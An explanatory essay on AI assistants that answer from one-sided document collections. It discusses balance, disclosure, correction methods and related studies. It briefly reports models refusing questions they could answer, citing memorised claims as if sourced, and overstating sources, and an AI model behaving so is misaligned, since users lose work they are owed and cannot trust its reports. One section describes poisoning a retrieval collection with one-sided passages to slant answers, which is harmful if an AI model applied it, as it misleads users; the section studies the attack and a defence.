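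The stronger objection is that OpenAI tells models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and to consider what developers implicitly want. In one of its examples, a recipe app's assistant declines to discuss sports news although the developer never mentioned sports. By the same reasoning, a landlords' assistant might infer that its owner doesn't want it to volunteer the tenants' case. The 2026 version may strengthen this objection, since Newsroom America reports that it adds a subsection on using context to understand people's intentions. But the recipe assistant only narrows the range of subjects, and the user can see this. An assistant that answers a contested question from one side, in a neutral voice, changes the content of the answer without the user knowing.

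In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The approved response gives the distance in kilometres and mentions that the model can't answer in miles. OpenAI marks the same figure without that remark as a violation because it misleads the user. This suggests that the model in the landlord case should answer from the passages as instructed, attribute the claims to the association, and mention that the passages come from one side. OpenAI's honesty rule supports this, since by default a model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Here too, only an explicit instruction can override the default.

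A model can only follow this reading if it can detect that the passages are one-sided. It may recognise from its training that a well-known debate has another side, but it probably won't for an obscure local dispute. The responsibility then falls back on the owner, who knows what is in the collection.

### Three views of who may decide

One company's rules don't settle who should decide whether an assistant gives balanced answers. One view is that its owner should. A landlords' association has no duty to print the tenants' union's arguments in its newsletter, and it is hard to see why putting the newsletter into an assistant should create one. Owners are also blamed for what their assistants tell people, so they have a good reason to exclude material they can't vet. OpenAI also argues that if models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society,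 OpenAI would be judging moral questions for everybody. Similarly, forcing every owner to be balanced would mean that a few model developers decided which positions on rent control, abortion or immigration were serious.

The newsletter comparison is imperfect because newsletter readers know that an editor chose the articles, while a visitor who types in a question gets what looks like a reply to it, in the same fluent style that a disinterested assistant would use. On the second view, the user is owed balance whoever owns the collection, because the user will act on the answer and usually can't see what is missing. The association, unlike the visitor, knows how many studies it had to choose from. When people ask for advice from someone who knows that much more than they do, they generally expect that person not to exploit the advantage.

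Taken literally, though, a duty to balance every answer would rule out assistants that nobody objects to. A political party could not offer an assistant that explains its manifesto without also presenting its opponents' replies, and a debating coach could not build one that only argues against the user.

On the third view, openly partisan assistants are acceptable as long as they are labelled. The label lets users judge for themselves how far to discount what they read and whether to look elsewhere, and it leaves owners free to speak. People already rely on this arrangement when they read a newspaper's opinion pages or listen to a barrister. One of the approximations that Fisher and colleagues propose applies to the market as a whole, in which assistants with different leanings could together represent a range of views that no single assistant does.

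The evidence on selection gives reason to doubt that labels are enough. Many of Enke's participants knew the selection procedure, which is more than any label would tell them, and still ignored the hidden numbers. Readers who allow for selection, like the legislator voting on repeal, still lack the missing information. A diverse market helps only people who consult more than one assistant. So a label makes a one-sided answer more honest but not as useful as a balanced one, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the user wants from the answer and how much harm a mistake could do.

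### Six cases

The three views agree more often in practice than in principle. The table gives what each would require in its simplest form.

| Collection | The owner decides | The user is owed balance | A label is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manual | Acceptable | Acceptable for most questions | Acceptable, and the label is obvious |
| Party manifesto | Acceptable | Must include opponents' replies | Acceptable if the party's name is on it |
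| Church's teachings | Acceptable | Must include other beliefs | Acceptable if the church's name is on it |
| Drug maker's patient service | Acceptable within the law | Must include independent evidence and alternatives | Acceptable if the company's name is on it |
| Think tank presented as neutral | Acceptable unless it amounts to deception | Must include competing research | Unacceptable |
| User's own one-sided folder | Acceptable, since the user is the owner | Must mention the other side | Acceptable, since the user chose the files |

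**A product manual** mostly answers uncontested questions, such as what a dishwasher's error code means. But if an owner asks whether a cheaper filter from another company works as well, or whether the extended warranty is worth buying, the manufacturer has a financial interest in the answer and independent testers may disagree. A manufacturer can reasonably limit its assistant to its own products, as in OpenAI's example of a shop's assistant that steers customers away from questions about competitors. The assistant should then say that it can't compare filters. That limit doesn't justify using the manual to tell the customer that only the expensive filter is safe.

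People consult a party manifesto because it is one-sided. Someone who asks what the party would do about rents wants the party's policy, and adding its opponents' objections would make the answer less useful. Whether the policy would work is a harder question. An assistant that replies "the party expects this to lower rents" reports the party's position accurately, whereas "this will lower rents" presents a campaign claim as fact. Attributing the claim largely avoids this problem without putting the party at a disadvantage. But attribution doesn't excuse false statements. If the manifesto gets last year's unemployment rate wrong, the figure is still a factual error when it is attributed to the party.

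**A church's teachings** resemble a manifesto in most respects. Whether God exists is contested by any sensible test, but a church's assistant can explain what the church teaches about the afterlife without surveying other religions, because the user asked only about that church. Two kinds of question need more care. The first concerns doctrine. Believers often disagree about it, and a collection of only official documents can omit disputes that members would want to know about. The second is a request for practical help, such as whether to leave a violent husband or stop taking a medicine. A collection of doctrine is the wrong source for an answer on which someone's safety depends, even if the user knows whose assistant it is.

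**A drug maker's patient service** is the clearest case where labelling the assistant as the company's own is not enough. Patients know that the company wants to sell the drug, but they don't know about the trials it would prefer not to discuss, and they may be ill, frightened and unable to judge a study. As with the antidepressant trials, even a collection of genuine journal articles could mislead them. US rules already require advertisements for prescription drugs to present a fair balance of benefits and risks, so the company cannot decide this alone. How those rules apply to a particular assistant may depend on what it does. For questions about storage or missed doses, the approved leaflet is the right collection. When a patient asks whether to take this drug or another treatment, the service should draw on independent evidence, not just the company's own studies, or leave the comparison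 to a doctor or pharmacist.

**A think tank presented as neutral** fails for a simpler reason, which is that it misleads visitors about whose view they are getting. Suppose the landlords fund a "Housing Evidence Centre" whose assistant searches the same 200 papers. The name gives visitors a reason to trust the answers and hides the landlords' interest, which might have made them cautious on the association's own website. Even someone who thinks owners should decide what goes into their collections can object to this, because being free to argue for your own side doesn't entitle you to pose as neutral. Many think tanks sincerely believe that they follow the evidence, and some do, but that belief doesn't excuse a collection that leaves out competent researchers who disagree. The centre can widen its collection or say whose view it represents.

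With **a user's own folder**, the person reading the answer controls the choice of documents. A campaigner who uploads ten papers against rent control and asks for a summary should get a faithful summary of those papers. If the campaigner instead asks whether rent control works, the assistant should mention that the folder covers only part of the debate, because on the reading above, uploading files is no more an explicit instruction to take a side than loading a collection is. The campaigner may already know this, but someone who inherited the folder from a colleague, or filled it over months with whatever they agreed with, may not. A user who doesn't want the reminder can turn it off by explicitly asking for one side. If the campaigner then puts the assistant on a public website, they become an owner and have to consider other people's understanding too.

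Across the six, the right answer seems to depend more on what the user is asking for than on who owns the documents. Owners may present their own position to people who came to learn it. They owe more to people who came to find out what is true or what to do, especially when the user can't easily check the answer and a mistake could do serious harm. This is a judgement, and someone who puts more weight on owners' freedom of speech could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, particularly for churches and parties.

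### When the government is the owner or the buyer

The case for the owner's discretion is less clear when the owner is a government. A visitor who distrusts the landlords can consult the tenants' union, but nobody can turn to a rival national government for official guidance. Citizens also pay for the service whatever their politics. On the other hand, governments have always explained and defended their own policies, and a government that promises answers only from official sources has at least told users where the answers come from.

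In the United States, the White House has addressed neutrality mainly through government purchasing. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them. This exception comes close to the view that a one-sided answer is acceptable if it is labelled. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to other customers.

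The order also illustrates Fisher and colleagues' point about taking positions. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideological dogma that models should not favour, so it takes a side on one contested question while requiring models to be neutral on all such questions. A developer that wants federal contracts has to guess whether an even-handed answer about diversity programmes would count as neutral.

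In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued instructions for applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors have to supply documentation about their models and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It is less clear how strictly agencies have enforced this since. A company bidding for a contract should check for later guidance, since agencies can change contract terms even if the order stays the same.

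As worded, the neutrality principle covers judgements that developers build into a model. It doesn't obviously cover the documents that an agency gives the model to search. Google and xAI could fully comply even if America.gov answered a question about vaccines and autism from the CDC's rewritten page.

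## Ways to correct a slanted answer

If a collection contains both sides of a debate, even unevenly, an assistant can correct a slanted answer by choosing different passages. The landlords' assistant has only one side to choose from, so it must tell visitors what is missing, get the missing arguments from another source, or decline to answer the question.

### How a few one-sided documents change the answers

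Yang and colleagues tested how far accurate but one-sided documents shift an assistant's answers, and whether a simple correction can shift them back. They used 210 contested questions on 42 topics, including whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. Their collection of about 52,000 documents contained ProCon arguments on both sides and neutral Wikipedia passages.

They then added two, four, five or seven documents on each topic, all on the same side. A language model had written these from ProCon's material. Two reviewers checked 252 of them and, after settling disagreements, judged every one factually supported. On average, the additions made up 6.4% to 18.9% of a topic's debate documents.

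For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer from the five top-ranked documents. Another model, GPT-5 mini, labelled the answer +1 if it was in favour, −1 if it was against and 0 if it was neutral. The stance score is the average label:

$$s=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'}v(a_q)$$

Here *v*(*a*) is the label of an answer, and *Q*′ is the set of questions with a usable answer. Refusals don't count, so a model can't improve its score by declining to answer.

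| Added share of debate documents | Score with documents in favour added | Score with documents against added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With nothing added, the score was +0.043. A score of +0.373 means that answers in favour outnumbered answers against by 78 out of 209.

The search step gave the added documents disproportionate influence. At the highest level, they made up less than 19% of the debate documents but filled 35% of the places in the generator's prompt when they were in favour and 28% when they were against.

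### Reserving places for each side

The correction works between the retriever and the generator. A small classifier labels the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral. Software then picks the highest-ranked documents from each group: two for, two against and one neutral. If a group has too few documents, the software looks further down the ranking, as far as 50th place. It fills any places still empty with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever their side. An added instruction tells the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly.

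From the public library's ten passages on rent control, the quota would select the two passages defending rent control, ranked sixth and eighth, which is a clear improvement on five critical passages. The two critical places would go to the industry report's summary and its press release. The last place would go to the same report's conclusion, since none of the ten passages is neutral. A quota for stance doesn't remove duplicates, so the library would have to do that separately.

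Yang and colleagues compared the quota alone, the instruction alone and both together.

| Documents added | No correction | Instruction alone | Quota alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| In favour, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

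Most of the correction came from the quota. The instruction alone hardly helped when the added documents were against, presumably because the generator can't use arguments that aren't in its input. Adding the instruction to the quota brought the score closer to zero in all four cases, with the largest change where the quota alone had left a score of +0.153. Classifier errors don't explain that score, because it was still +0.137 on questions where the classifier had labelled every selected document correctly.

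Unlike retraining the embedder, the correction needed no adjustment for each generator. With documents in favour added at the highest level, four other models scored between +0.318 and +0.495 without the correction and between +0.045 and +0.063 with it. It also didn't seem to remove useful content, unlike some of the debiasing methods in the previous tests. On the original collection, GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of arguments at 4.0 out of 5 without the correction and 4.5 with it, while its accuracy ratings barely changed. Labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer.

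Choosing varied documents does not ensure that both sides are represented, because different arguments can support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues also tried a standard method that picks relevant documents unlike those it has already picked. When the added documents took the "against" side, this method selected slightly fewer of them than the quota did, yet the score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the quota alone.

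The quota depends on the classifier, which labelled about 90% of the added documents correctly. In one case, two documents defended electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier wrongly labelled them as opposing the machines because of their negative tone. Both filled the places reserved for opposing documents, so the generator received four documents in favour, one neutral and none against.

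### Why an average of zero can mislead

Like the political bias scores in the earlier tests, the stance score can be zero even if every answer is one-sided, because 105 answers for and 105 against cancel out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a score statistically indistinguishable from zero doesn't establish balance.

The score can also miss a consistent political slant, because "for" and "against" depend on how the question is worded. A liberal assistant would be for a ban on assault weapons and against a ban on abortion. If half the questions put the liberal position as "for" and half as "against", its answers would average zero. The score worked well in this experiment because the added documents all pushed the answers in the same direction, and Yang and colleagues could compare the answers from before and after the documents were added.

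Zero is also the wrong target when most of the evidence favours one side, because two documents for and two against would create false balance. An owner could keep the reserved places, so the generator receives the minority's best argument, and add a document that shows how much support each side has.

### Writing a summary that uses every document

A quota controls what the generator reads, but the generator can still neglect some of it when writing. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system modelled on a panel discussion. The system takes about ten documents that disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether law school is worth it.

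1. A language model reads extracts from all the documents and plans a few topics, such as cost and job prospects.
2. For each topic, a "moderator" model picks the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one.
3. A "speaker", which is a separate call to the model, sees passages from only one document. It lists the facts there that support a yes and those that support a no.
4. Software collects these facts in an outline, along with their sources and sides.
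5. The model writes the summary from the outline, with one paragraph per topic.

Balepur and colleagues tested MoDS with GPT-4 on two sets of questions, one of which had 183 questions from the debate site Debatepedia. On that set, three-paragraph summaries from MoDS cited 87% of the documents, compared with 59% for summaries written from a single prompt. The average paragraph cited 61% of the documents with MoDS and 28% with the single prompt. MoDS also came closer to citing equal numbers of documents from each side.

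Participants in a 76-person study rated the Debatepedia summaries from MoDS 4.03 out of 5 for balance, compared with 3.55 for those from a single prompt. For individual paragraphs, the scores were 3.84 and 2.78. Whole summaries from the two methods were equally readable, but the MoDS paragraphs were slightly harder to read.

Giving each document its own speaker seems to matter most. When one prompt handled all the speakers, the share of documents under each topic in the outline fell from 78% to 46%. A method that needs less computation, summarising each document separately and then merging the summaries, did nearly as well over the whole text, but its individual paragraphs cited only 36% of the documents. Someone who read only the paragraph on cost could therefore still get a one-sided view.

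MoDS calls the model many times for each answer, so it suits a briefing paper better than a quick reply on a website. It also aims for an equal split between the two sides, and Balepur and colleagues restrict it to questions where both answers are equally valid. Their measure of balance counts the cited documents on each side, so a summary could score well while giving each document on one side a full sentence and each document on the other only a clause.

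### Defending against deliberate one-sided additions

Outsiders can try to slant an open collection. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, added accurate passages that all took one side to a collection of Wikipedia pages covering 452 open questions. When they added five per question, these passages made up more than 90% of the top five passages retrieved.

Fact-checking didn't expose the added passages, because an automated checker found support for 73% to 79% of their verifiable claims, compared with 63% for the original passages. The answers also shifted even though the prompt included an instruction to think critically. The shift was broadly similar in size for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the much larger GPT-4.1.

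Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, finds the direction in which the vectors of the retrieved passages differ most, which usually separates support from opposition. It then removes any group of passages that are unusually close to the question and lean strongly to one side. When five or ten passages had been planted in the collection, BiasDef cut their share of the top five places to about 20%, and the average shift in one generator's answers fell to roughly a ninth of what it had been. But it also lost about 12% of the relevant passages when nobody had tampered with the collection.

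BiasDef treats the collection before the additions as the standard, and Wu and Saxena measure bias as a shift away from it. On the landlords' collection, a perfect result would therefore restore the landlords' slant. If a tenants' group added some of its research, the filter might remove it.

### When the other side is missing

The quota can't balance the answer if all 4,000 passages oppose rent control. The software would search as far as 50th place for a passage in favour, find none, and fill the empty places with more of the landlords' papers. A classifier error could hide the failure, for example if a brief that warmly recommends housing vouchers over rent control were counted as supporting rent control. Yang and colleagues didn't test this situation. Their software failed to fill the quota in only 10 of 420 cases, always for lack of a neutral document.

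Matching the range of opinion in the collection wouldn't help either. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) proposes this goal for retrieval assistants but acknowledges that it may fail if the collection is a biased sample.

The owner can correct the slant most directly by adding the missing research, after which a quota can work. If the owner won't or can't, the assistant has four options. The sample answers below are for the visitor who asks the landlords' assistant whether rent control reduces housing supply. The association's briefs and the university study are invented, but the economists' poll is real and dates from 2012.

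### Attributing the answer and stating its scope

The assistant can attribute the claims to the association and add a scope statement, a sentence that identifies the collection the answer is based on and what that collection leaves out.

> The landlords' association says yes. Its briefs report that owners sell or convert controlled flats and that developers invest elsewhere. This assistant searches only the association's papers, which contain no research from tenants' groups or independent researchers, some of whom dispute parts of this account.

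This approach follows the owner's restriction almost completely, since only the last sentence of the answer goes beyond the association's papers. Its main drawback is that the visitor learns that another side exists but not what that side argues.

Models can follow this kind of instruction fairly well when the gap is obvious. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot in which two models were asked three-part questions and given material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of the gaps from its own knowledge and Llama 3.1 8B filled 90%. When one added sentence told them to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part, the figures fell to 0% and 6%.

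The gap in the landlords' collection is less obvious because every retrieved passage answers the visitor's question, so nothing in the prompt looks incomplete. The model also can't tell from eight passages what the other 3,992 lack. The owner therefore has to write the scope statement or give the model the facts to write it.

Attribution also has to be accurate. Mohammadi found that models told to stay within the material still sometimes overstated it, for example by turning "Many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". A stronger judge model detected unsupported additions of this general kind in 17% to 19% of the parts that the material covered. If a landlords' brief reports that rent control *may* reduce supply in some cities, an answer that cites the brief but drops the "may" misrepresents it.

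### Adding the model's own knowledge

The assistant can add the arguments for rent control that the generator learned in training, and mark where they came from.

> The landlords' association says yes. Its briefs report that owners sell or convert controlled flats and that developers invest elsewhere. The following points come from the language model's general knowledge, not the association's papers, and have no source you can check. Many rent-control laws exempt new buildings, so some researchers expect little effect on construction. Supporters of rent control argue that letting tenants stay in their homes is worth some loss of supply.

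The visitor now gets the other side's arguments, but without evidence for them. The model may invent facts, especially about an obscure local law, and its own political leaning may affect which arguments it picks. The second paragraph also breaks an instruction to use only the passages, so the owner has to permit it.

It is hard to mark reliably which claims come from the model's own knowledge. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a number, usually a date, in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If a model still gave the original number, it had answered from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the tested claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of those claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages.

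Software can't yet correct the labels after the model has written its answer. Checking whether a passage supported each claim did no better than chance at finding claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues' own detector was right less than half the time when they used it to flag claims. A safer design would call the model twice, once with the passages and once without, and have the software label everything from the second call as general knowledge. Some claims from memory could still appear in the output of the first call.

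A model may draw on its own knowledge even when the assistant's owner forbids it. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) asked ten models 1,024 textbook questions that each called for one kind of explanation, such as the economic causes of Rome's fall. The models received only documents that supported the requested explanation. On the simplest questions, just 36% to 50% of the explanations in their answers were of the requested kind. The study tested different kinds of explanation, not opposing sides of a debate, but the result suggests that an answer could include unlabeled arguments from outside the landlords' papers.

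### Searching outside the collection

An assistant with access to the web, or to a second collection, can look for the missing evidence and cite it.

> Rent control probably reduces the supply of rental housing, though the effect depends on the law. The landlords' association reports that owners sell or convert controlled flats and that developers invest elsewhere. Outside the association's papers, a university study of a law that exempts new buildings found little change in construction, although owners withdrew some existing flats. In a 2012 poll of prominent economists, 81% disagreed that rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing, and 2% agreed. Supporters also value the security rent control gives tenants, which is a separate question from supply.

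This is the most useful of the four answers, and the only one that shows how much support each side has. It is also the furthest from what the association set out to build. The association would be responsible for sources it hasn't vetted, and the assistant could retrieve deliberately planted material that a closed collection keeps out. An approved list of outside sources would reduce both problems, but someone would have to compile it fairly.

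If the assistant searches by repeating the visitor's question, it may only find more critics, because embedding models capture stance poorly. Separate searches on exemptions for new buildings and on tenants' security would probably work better.

More searching can make a model less likely to respond that it lacks an answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features too new for the collection. They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Compared with no search, a single search made models significantly more likely to respond that they lacked an answer in 38 of the 40. Allowing up to two more searches significantly lowered that rate in 30 of the 40 and hardly improved accuracy on answerable questions.

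Other tests also suggest that an outside search may make an answer worse if it finds no good evidence for the other side. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the open web gave the most accurate answers of four sources, but models were worse at recognising questions they couldn't answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that when researchers removed every document supporting the correct answer, all the search agents tested did worse than they had without searching.

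### Declining to answer

The assistant can refuse the contested question and send the visitor elsewhere.

> This assistant can't give you a balanced answer on whether rent control reduces housing supply, because it searches only papers from the landlords' association. It can explain the association's position if you'd like. You could look for independent research at a public library or a university that studies housing.

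Declining to answer avoids both invented facts and a slanted answer, and it respects the owner's restriction. But the visitor gets no information, not even the landlords' evidence, which may well be right on this narrow question. An assistant that declined every contested question would also be of little use to an association that built it to explain its views.

A general instruction to decline when the documents contain no answer won't produce this response, because the landlords' papers do contain one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that such instructions worked in small models when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The misleading passages in that test contained false answers, and the landlords' accurate papers should be even harder for a model to reject. The owner would instead have to list the subjects on which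 the assistant should decline.

Models also decline at the wrong times. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen model declined to answer 12% of the questions for which it had enough information. *MARO* (2026) reviews research on responses that decline and then answer anyway. On a landlords' website, such a response would give the visitor the slanted answer after a disclaimer.

A worse failure is to treat what is missing from the collection as if it didn't exist. When Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model's answer was that it gave none because there was no such item. The armour was newer than the collection. A landlords' assistant that made the same mistake might tell visitors there is no evidence that rent control helps tenants.

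### Which response suits which assistant

The choice depends on what the visitor came for, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the owner will allow outside material. The table applies these criteria to the earlier cases.

| Assistant | Most suitable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords' association website | Attribute and state the scope | The association may present its own view, but visitors need to know whose it is |
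| Party manifesto | Attribute, with a short scope statement | Most users want the party's position |
| "Housing Evidence Centre" that claims to be neutral | Search outside, or add the missing research | Visitors expect an account of all the evidence |
| Drug maker's patient service | Decline to compare treatments and refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist | An invented or one-sided claim could injure someone |
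| User's own folder | Attribute, then offer marked general knowledge or an outside search | The user set the restriction and can lift it |

General knowledge that is marked as such works best for well-known debates where a mistake would do little harm. It would be a poor choice for the drug maker, even with a prominent label, because a frightened patient may act on a plausible claim without checking it.

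An assistant can also combine methods. The landlords' assistant could attribute its answer by default and offer to search an approved list of outside sources. The association would keep control of what its own papers are used for, and visitors could get the other side with one click. The offer would mainly help visitors who already suspect something is missing, so the scope statement would still have to come first.

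## Telling users what the collection contains

A visitor who learns that the landlords' assistant searches only the association's own papers can treat its answers with more caution. To judge how much, the visitor would also need to know how the association chose the papers, who paid for them and what it left out. The association already has most of this information and could publish it cheaply. Experiments give mixed results on whether readers would use it well.

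### What citations leave out

Every citation points to a passage the assistant used, so a visitor could open all eight links in the answer about rent control without learning anything about research the association never loaded. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five search systems using 11,000 real queries, found that the same query can produce very different sets of sources on different systems. Visitors could therefore spot some of the gaps by comparing several systems, but those who use only one have nothing to compare its sources with.

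Few people check the links in an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 participants to put ten questions each to a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, although trust was lower with random links than with relevant ones. They used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Making links more prominent may not help much. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested four ways of displaying sources on 394 participants. People hovered over the sources much more often in the more visible designs, but they rarely clicked on them in any of the four.

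In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI on nine public issues. Adding links raised trust whether or not the links were valid. The increase was significant for only three issues, which didn't include gun control, immigration or taxes, perhaps because people already had firm views on those. Adding citations to the landlords' answer could make it more convincing without making it more balanced.

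### What to disclose, and where

An owner can describe the collection in three places: the interface, the answers and a public record. Everyone sees the interface, but people who came to ask a question will read only a sentence or two there. Each answer can include whatever matters to that question. The public record, a web page with a fixed address and dated versions, has room for details that journalists, researchers and rival groups may want.

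| Item | What the landlords' association would disclose | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and funding | The association runs the assistant and pays for it with landlords' membership fees | Interface |
| Selection rule | Every brief, submission and survey the association has published since 2010, and nothing by anyone else | Interface in short, public record in full |
| Size and dates | 200 papers from 2010 to 2026, with the date of the latest update | Public record, and the answer if newer evidence could change it |
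| Kinds of source | 120 briefs, 50 submissions to legislators and 30 surveys of members | Public record |
| Known gaps | No research from tenants' groups or independent researchers | Answer |
| Ability to look further | The assistant can't search the web or any other collection | Interface |

The selection rule is probably the most useful thing to tell users, because the same five favourable studies can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how the owner chose them. A rule can easily be too vague to help. For example, "relevant, high-quality research" describes nearly every collection, including one whose owner has removed opposing views. A good rule is specific enough for an outsider to predict whether the owner would include a new paper.

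Owners can look for gaps they don't already know about. The association could write down the 50 contested questions its visitors are most likely to ask, list the serious positions on each, and record which positions have no document in the collection. Software could then attach the right warning whenever a visitor's question matches one on the list. Someone outside the association should help list the positions, since its staff may not take the tenants' best arguments seriously.

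The dated versions matter because owners can change a collection without telling anyone. With a public record of Truth Search AI's sources, reporters could have checked whether Truth Social had limited them, instead of having to infer it from the citations.

### Three kinds of document to copy

Machine learning researchers already have a format for describing a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a datasheet, modeled on those for electronic components, that covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), its questions include who created the dataset and on whose behalf, who funded it, and whether it contains every possible item or only a sample of a larger set. To answer the question about samples, the landlords would have to say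 that their 200 papers are a small part of the research on rent control. A complete datasheet has more than fifty questions, so *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) proposes shorter "data briefs" for projects that lack the resources to write full ones. Either format would be better suited to the public record than to the interface.

Medical researchers use PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question. PRISMA asks reviewers to publish a diagram showing how many records their search found, how many they excluded at each stage and how many they kept. Suppose the landlords' "Housing Evidence Centre", which presents itself as neutral, did the same:

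| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 640 |
| Duplicates removed | 140 |
| Excluded as off-topic | 220 |
| Read in full | 280 |
| Excluded after reading | 80 |
| Loaded into the collection | 200 |

A visitor can now see that the centre read 280 relevant papers and rejected 80, but not whether the rejections were fair. If 190 of the 200 papers in the collection report that rent control harms supply, but only 10 of the 80 rejected papers do, the centre has turned a 71% majority into a 95% one. Under PRISMA, reviewers don't have to report how many excluded studies reached each conclusion. They are expected to cite studies that appeared to qualify but were excluded, and to explain why, so a determined reader could work out the numbers. An owner of a contested collection should publish them directly.

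Counts are of little use for the association's own website, because the association never searched for other people's research. A public library's collection policy is a better model. Such policies typically explain who chooses the books, by what criteria, when staff withdraw them, and how a resident can request a new book or object to an existing one. A similar request procedure would be a useful addition to a datasheet. If the tenants' union could submit a paper, the association would have to accept it or tell the union which part of the selection rule the paper failed.

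### A weak notice and a strong one

A weak notice on the landlords' website might read:

> Our AI assistant draws on hundreds of trusted research papers to answer your housing questions. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

This could all be true, but it leaves out who wrote the papers. The advice to check doesn't help much either, since a visitor who follows the links will find that the papers support the answer. Li and Aral tested a somewhat similar notice, Google's explanation of how its AI search works, which lists pros and cons and refers to "high quality web results". It had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

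A strong notice would have a part for each place. Above the question box:

> This assistant answers only from papers by the Landlords' Association, which represents owners of rental property and opposes rent control. It can't search anything else.

Below an answer about rent control:

> None of the papers used for this answer comes from a tenants' group or an independent researcher. You can see what is in the collection, how we chose it and how to suggest a paper.

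The link leads to the public record, with the remaining items from the table. The text above the question box is about as long as the whole weak notice, but it identifies the association's interest and which side it favors, so visitors don't have to guess which way to correct for it.

### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students take part as either estimators, who estimated the value of the coins in six jars, or advisers, who helped them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

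One group of advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimates were too high, and in one of these groups a line in large, bold type below the advice told the estimator so. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
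|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, their advice rose by $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

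The result is harder to interpret because participants generally underestimated the value of the jars, which averaged $18.16, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates varied so much that errors were larger. The fall in estimators' pay also narrowly missed statistical significance. A second experiment with 261 people used houses near the university, which participants could judge better and which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500.

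A third experiment in Cain's dissertation compared weak and strong warnings. Before estimating quantities such as the US population, 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer or someone who wanted a low one. Others were told that it was random, or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them in some direction. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. Telling users which way a collection is slanted may therefore not be enough to counter the slant.

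Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, however. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harmful effects of disclosure. They are sceptical of the most favourable results, which they think come from experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

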